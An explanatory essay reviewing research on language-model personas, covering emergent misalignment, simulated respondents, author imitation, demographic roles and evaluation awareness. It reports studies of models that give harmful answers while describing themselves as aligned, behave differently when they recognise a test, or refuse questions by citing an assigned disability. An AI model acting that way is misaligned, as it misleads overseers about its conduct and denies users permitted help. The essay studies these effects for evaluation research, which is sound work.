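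Two of Li and colleagues' other results are harder for the theory to explain. Converting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Yet a person who gives bad medical advice in conversation should seem about as untrustworthy when they write the same advice into a program. The researchers also took a direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had adopted the same evil character, this should have made the medical model less misaligned. Instead, its misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction cut them to 1.3%.

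How far a trait spreads also depends on which part of the network training changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates of bad answers approximately fitted a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

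Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, to use invented values, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give them to 50% of questions about home repairs. Roughly the same line often fitted all five models, though predictions for a model left out of the fit were much more accurate for sycophancy than for unsafe advice.

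Models trained for less time were lower on the line, having learned less of the trait on both subjects. But when Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the last three layers, the line for unsafe answers became flatter. From medical advice to home repairs, its slope β was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they changed only the first three. A model could therefore learn the unsafe medical answers well while giving fewer unsafe answers on other subjects. The training examples were the same in both cases, so we can't predict this difference by asking what sort of character would give the medical answers. Sycophancy spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers changed, so it behaved more like a trait of a whole character.

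The effect also seems to depend on when the training happens. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pre-training progressed. If pre-training steadily improved a model's knowledge of what malicious people are like, the effect should have been more stable.

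### Do misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned?

A coherent character would presumably act and describe itself consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by training Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers. They asked 350 questions ten times each and counted how many got at least one harmful response. They also asked each model which fit it better, a description of an aligned AI or of a misaligned one.

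| Training data | Questions with a harmful response | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows behaved harmfully but identified as aligned. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the insecure-code model which of two responses it was more likely to give, it picked its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

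*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, separates three hypotheses: that a single direction inside a model controls a trait in most contexts, that these directions combine into a space of characters, and that stable regions of this space correspond to coherent personalities. Weckauff and colleagues' results are evidence mainly against the third, because they suggest that training can change what a model does without changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for behavior and self-description were almost unrelated inside each model.

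But a malicious character might lie about being malicious, so these results could also fit the persona theory. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Researchers could check whether a model is lying when it claims to be aligned by using a probe that still works during role play, such as von Klinski and colleagues'.

### How much of a model's behavior does the character explain?

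Reinforcement learning can produce skills that no human author has shown, as it did in AlphaZero. Marks and colleagues accept that language models could develop goals in this way. They think this is less likely in current post-training, because the training rewards behavior a helpful person could plausibly show, and the network can easily earn those rewards by adapting a character it already has. They expect this argument to weaken if developers train models on tasks very unlike human conversation, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

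What lies outside the character could take several forms. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. At the other, it works like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism could choose among characters. For example, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

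An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that a post-trained model does more than predict text neutrally. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue as the user. It chose the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles whether the model itself has acquired preferences or the Assistant's preferences have carried over into text written by other characters.

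They think the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but they are unsure whether it is complete or will remain accurate. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory was no worse a guide to behavior by the end of the year. They expect longer post-training to make models less like their base versions, but they also note that pre-training data now includes text about earlier chatbots, so newer models can learn a more detailed AI character before post-training begins.

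## What do evaluations that use personas measure?

Evaluators use personas in three ways. They have a model answer surveys in place of people, have it play a user or student who talks to another system, or give the model being tested a role and check whether its behavior changes. Each use depends on an assumption about what a model infers from a description of a person.

| Use | What evaluators want to learn | What they have to assume |
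|---|---|---|
| Simulated respondents | What a group of people thinks | The description leads the model to the right mix of people, including those who disagree with their own group |
| Simulated users or students | How a system treats such people | The model can write with their knowledge and habits, and the system responds as it would to a real person |
| Assigned roles | Whether the tested model's behavior depends on its role | Any change comes from what the role implies about a person, not from the extra text |

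### Simulated survey respondents

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with the participants' answers. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion questions with those of demographic groups. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reviews this research and reports that early studies found models could approximate some groups' answers, but that Santurkar and colleagues found systematic differences between public opinion and the opinions models expressed.

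A model can identify the right group and still simulate it badly. If 60% of a group favors a policy, simulated members should favor it in about 60% of runs. If the model always gives the group's most common answer, they will favor it in every run.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined how much a description could help in principle. They used regression to predict people's ratings from facts about the raters, in ten datasets where several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. Those facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. (The study's text gives a minimum of 1.4%, but its table includes a dataset at 0.5%.) For votes in the 2012 US presidential election, the survey data explained 72%, probably in part because the survey also covered people's attitudes and behavior.

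If a description explains a share R² of the variance and is the only information available, the best linear prediction from it shrinks the typical error by

1 − √(1 − R²)

Compared with always predicting the average judgment, predictions with an R² of 5% reduce the root-mean-square error by 2.5%, and predictions with an R² of 72% reduce it by 47%. So when a model predicts a rater's judgments poorly from a description, the description may contain too little information about that rater.

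Hu and Collier then gave six models the descriptions. Adding them slightly reduced the variance that GPT-4's predictions explained in three of four rating tasks. On survey questions, where the descriptions were often more informative, the best model captured 81% of the variance that a regression could explain, a strong result because only the regression had been fitted to the real answers. These models date from 2023, but newer models would still be limited by the information in the descriptions.

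More recent work has looked at whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to personas made the models' representations of them more alike, and that prompt length didn't explain this. On questions about politics, morality and the appeal of websites, how much groups disagreed in simulation correlated only weakly or negatively with how much they disagreed in reality.

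*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that the models that most faithfully followed their personas exaggerated personality differences far beyond those among real people. In free text, the eight models kept attributes such as gender and country but dropped age and social class. Most were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

One of these studies found too little difference between personas and the other found too much, but they could both be right if models reduce people to types. If every simulated extrovert is equally and extremely outgoing, extroverts will differ too much from introverts and too little from each other. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* describes evidence that models also sometimes gave a persona the attitudes typical of its demographic group instead of the ones the prompt specified.

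### Can a capable model play a novice?

Testing a chatbot over several turns requires someone to write the user's messages, and using a model is cheaper than hiring a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes mental health tests that use simulated users. When the simulated user is a student or a beginner, the model playing that user has to leave out what a real one wouldn't know and make the mistakes a real one would make.

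People's mistakes often follow a rule. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so they calculate 52 − 38 as 26. The same children correctly calculate 85 − 32 as 53, because that problem needs no borrowing. A model told to get half of its problems wrong could match such a child's score by making random errors, but a tutoring program that detects the faulty rule would not find it in the model's answers.

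A base model should be able to reproduce such mistakes, because its training text contains many of them. ChatGPT described cars badly when impersonating a two-year-old, and Karvonen's chess model played badly after steering, but neither experiment tested whether the errors were ones that real toddlers or weak players make.

A simulated student may also learn too fast. Probes can still read a model's default answer while the model plays a character who believes something false. The historical characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' work mostly gave up their old beliefs after one mild objection. A simulated student might likewise drop a misconception at the first hint, which would make almost any tutor look effective.

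Researchers could check this by giving the same questions and explanations to real and simulated students. Besides the scores, they should compare how often each wrong answer occurs and how many students still give it after the explanation.

### Checking an imitation with attribution tools

Authorship attribution can test whether a simulated person writes like the real one. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked them to review a different kind of product in the same style.

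Gupta and Ishihara judged the imitations with LUAR, a network that places texts by the same author close together. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation passed if it was within 0.265 of the reviews the model had seen. They also counted the sentences each model copied exactly.

| Model | Imitations that passed | Copied sentences in 400 reviews |
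|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 1,433 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 40 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 81 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 14 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 5 |

Gemini's success came largely from copying. For example, it turned a reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". It copied about as much when the prompt strongly warned against copying. People repeat themselves too, but the researchers found only 58 exact matches when they compared half of each person's six reviews with the other half. On average, the other five models' imitations were further from the target than a review by a random other person.

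*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found the same pattern with 50 bloggers and an open model, Qwen 3 32B. It measured similarity instead of distance, so higher scores mean closer matches. Posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. The model's imitations scored between 0.494 and 0.508, hardly above the 0.484 for posts it wrote without any information about the blogger.

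The model did adapt to its targets, since LUAR could distinguish imitations of different bloggers very well. But the imitations all resembled one another more than they resembled any person's writing. A low LUAR score therefore doesn't prove that an imitation missed everything distinctive about its target. LUAR was trained on Reddit posts, and it may be separating people from machines by features that matter little in a particular evaluation.

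A model used as the judge gave a different result. It listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked how many appeared in a text. Imitations based on a written style profile had 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' own posts had 43%. Sawant's explanation is that a model had also written the profiles, so they steered the imitations toward the kind of trait that a model notices. The bloggers' own posts were an essential control, because no imitation should score higher than the real author on a test of authorship.

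Another problem is that the prompt can reveal the author's style, as Sawant's control without author information showed. When the prompt for a new post contained the first sentence of the blogger's real one, the judge decided that the blogger could have written 50% of the control posts. Replacing that sentence with a neutral summary lowered this to 22%.

How much a simulated person's writing style matters depends on the evaluation. It doesn't matter if they only pick option A or B. But we may learn little from a test of how a chatbot treats people who write badly if the simulated user writes like a chatbot. The tested model might also recognize that a model wrote the user's text, since Claude Fable 5.2 can usually identify which major lab's model wrote a text.

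### Roles assigned to the tested model

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on demographic roles. It assigned 19 personas, such as "a religious person" or "a lifelong Republican", to four models and tested them on 24 sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. It averaged the results over three wordings of the instruction and three runs of each. A persona described only as "a human" scored about the same as no persona, so assigning a role didn't by itself lower scores much.

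ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average at least a third lower with the physically disabled persona than with the "human" one. With the religious persona, its score on college chemistry fell by 69%. When asked directly, the same model responded that disability has nothing to do with skill at mathematics. In 58% of the errors with the disabled persona, the model declined to answer, often citing the disability. The rest were ordinary wrong answers, which are harder to notice because they don't mention the persona.

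Gupta and colleagues report that 80% of the personas did significantly worse on at least one set of questions. That is a lenient standard, because a persona could do significantly worse on one of the 24 sets by chance. The comparison between "a physically-disabled person" and "an able-bodied person" is more convincing, because the prompts are almost identical in length and form, yet the scores differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets.

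One of the three wordings told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona. A model that obeys has to decide what a disabled person knows about history, and its stereotypes supply the answer. The score therefore mixes at least three things. As a rough model,

score in the role = A × (1 − o × s)

where A is the model's score without a role, o is how often it lets the role limit its answers, and s is the share of the questions it could answer that it expects such a person to get wrong. If A is 90%, o is 0.8 and s is 0.25, the score is 72%. It is also 72% if o is 0.25 and s is 0.8, which describes a less obedient model with a much stronger stereotype. A weaker model that ignores its role and scores 72% on everything gets the same result. So a lower score in a role doesn't show whether a model is less able, more obedient or more prejudiced.

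GPT-4-Turbo was affected least often, but its accuracy still dropped significantly on at least one set for 42% of the personas. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 showed such a drop for every persona. The 2026 study of Igbo culture found that switching among ten personas changed leading models' accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the problem has shrunk. But that study used different personas and one narrow subject, so the drops Gupta and colleagues found may persist elsewhere. Personas may also have effects that accuracy doesn't measure. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* cites evidence that an assigned identity can change how a model responds to evidence, as partisanship does in people.

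### Evaluation awareness as a guess about the prompt's author

A test prompt has an author too, usually a researcher or a model working for one. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and much of it is an inference about who wrote the prompt:

odds(test | prompt) = odds(test) × P(prompt | evaluator) / P(prompt | ordinary user)

Suppose an evaluator is 500 times as likely as an ordinary user to write a certain prompt. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, a conversation containing that prompt has about a 33% chance of being a test. If half of all conversations are tests, the chance is 99.8%. During reinforcement learning, every conversation gets a grade, so a model could finish training greatly overestimating how common tests are.

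*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists some of the cues that a model is being tested, including multiple-choice options, stiffly formal questions and problems the model remembers from well-known benchmarks. As its title indicates, larger models rely less on the format of a prompt and more on its context. A persona prompt can also be a cue. Many users ask a chatbot to act as a lawyer, but few people other than researchers tell it to be a religious person and then ask it a chemistry exam question.

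In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the best-known measurement of how well models can tell tests from real conversations. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), their benchmark had nine leading models judge which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources were tests. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

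A model can recognize the type of author without knowing which one it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was in a test but attributed it to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. The paper also reports that one of OpenAI's own models used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety. Although the name was often wrong, the model was right that it was being tested, which is what mattered for its behavior.

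Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking a model afterward whether it was in a test doesn't show that it noticed while answering. Reading the model's written reasoning misses anything the model didn't write down. A grader may also overcount evaluation awareness. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) sometimes count a model's guess that the user is testing its boundaries, but ordinary users test boundaries too.

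Probes avoid some of these problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models it examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale, although the probes may detect little more than exam formatting. Researchers can also steer how a model behaves in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then edited its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

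It is less clear whether models use this awareness when nobody has trained them to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that awareness of being tested affected how often OpenAI's o3 misbehaved. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a study that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. At least one evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation, according to the same review.

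The problem is also growing. During a stage of o3's training meant only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic, but the new model's scores are weaker evidence of good behavior than the old model's.

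An example from GPT-6 Astra shows why. OpenAI gave the model hard hacking problems, with an illegitimate way to get the answer hidden in the testing software. Astra never tried to use it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, objects that in at least half of the attempts, Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Thinking about a grade isn't quite the same as recognizing a safety test, since a model may expect a grade for any task. But a model that suspects a trap has a reason to avoid it whatever its character. OpenAI has since added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card saying that the absence of failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

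Evaluators can make a test harder to recognize by building it from real use. The GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, includes forecasts of misbehavior based on a simulation of the company's own coding traffic. Evaluators can also vary how much the same task looks like a test and compare the model's behavior across versions. If the model behaves better when the prompt looks more like a test, it is probably responding to the evaluator.

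### How to design a fair test of a persona

Suppose researchers want to know whether telling a model that it is religious makes it worse at chemistry. Comparing one religious persona with no persona isn't enough, because a lower score could come from the extra text, the wording or an instruction to imitate someone's abilities. The scores below are invented and assume a test of 500 questions.

| Condition | Scores | Average |
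|---|---|---|
| No persona | 80% | 80% |
| Irrelevant persona of equal length, four wordings | 76%, 78%, 77%, 77% | 77% |
| Religious persona, four wordings | 70%, 62%, 76%, 72% | 70% |
| Religious persona, plus a request for the most accurate answer | 73%, 74%, 77%, 76% | 75% |
| No persona, questions in a religious writer's style | 79% | 79% |

The religious persona scores ten points below no persona, but the irrelevant one, such as a person who likes the color green, already costs three. The effect of the religious content is therefore

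effect = average over religious wordings − average over irrelevant wordings

or −7 points. Asking for the most accurate answer recovers five of these points, so most of the loss came from following the role. The remaining two points could be a stereotype that the request didn't overcome, or just noise.

The four wordings matter because they give such different results. A team that happened to choose the third pair of wordings would have found a loss of one point, and a team that chose the second would have found a loss of 16. With s as the standard deviation across k wordings of each persona, the standard error of the effect is

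√(s²religious / k + s²irrelevant / k)

The standard error here is about 3 points. With so few wordings, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2, so the experiment hasn't shown that religious personas do worse. The researchers need more wordings to narrow that interval, since adding thousands of questions would hardly help.

Writing a prompt in a particular style, without saying who wrote it, tests whether the model reacts to an inferred writer when no instruction assigns a role. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* used this approach and found that styles associated with less education caused especially large performance losses on CoQA, a test of reading comprehension in conversation. Human reviewers should check that the rewritten questions keep their meaning, and the same tool should produce versions in other styles for comparison.

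Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since the two need different remedies. To look for stereotypes, they can ask the same questions under two personas that differ in one word, such as "religious" and "atheist". If the model's reasoning mentions a test more often under one persona than under another, a difference in behavior may come from what the model inferred about the researcher rather than from the role.
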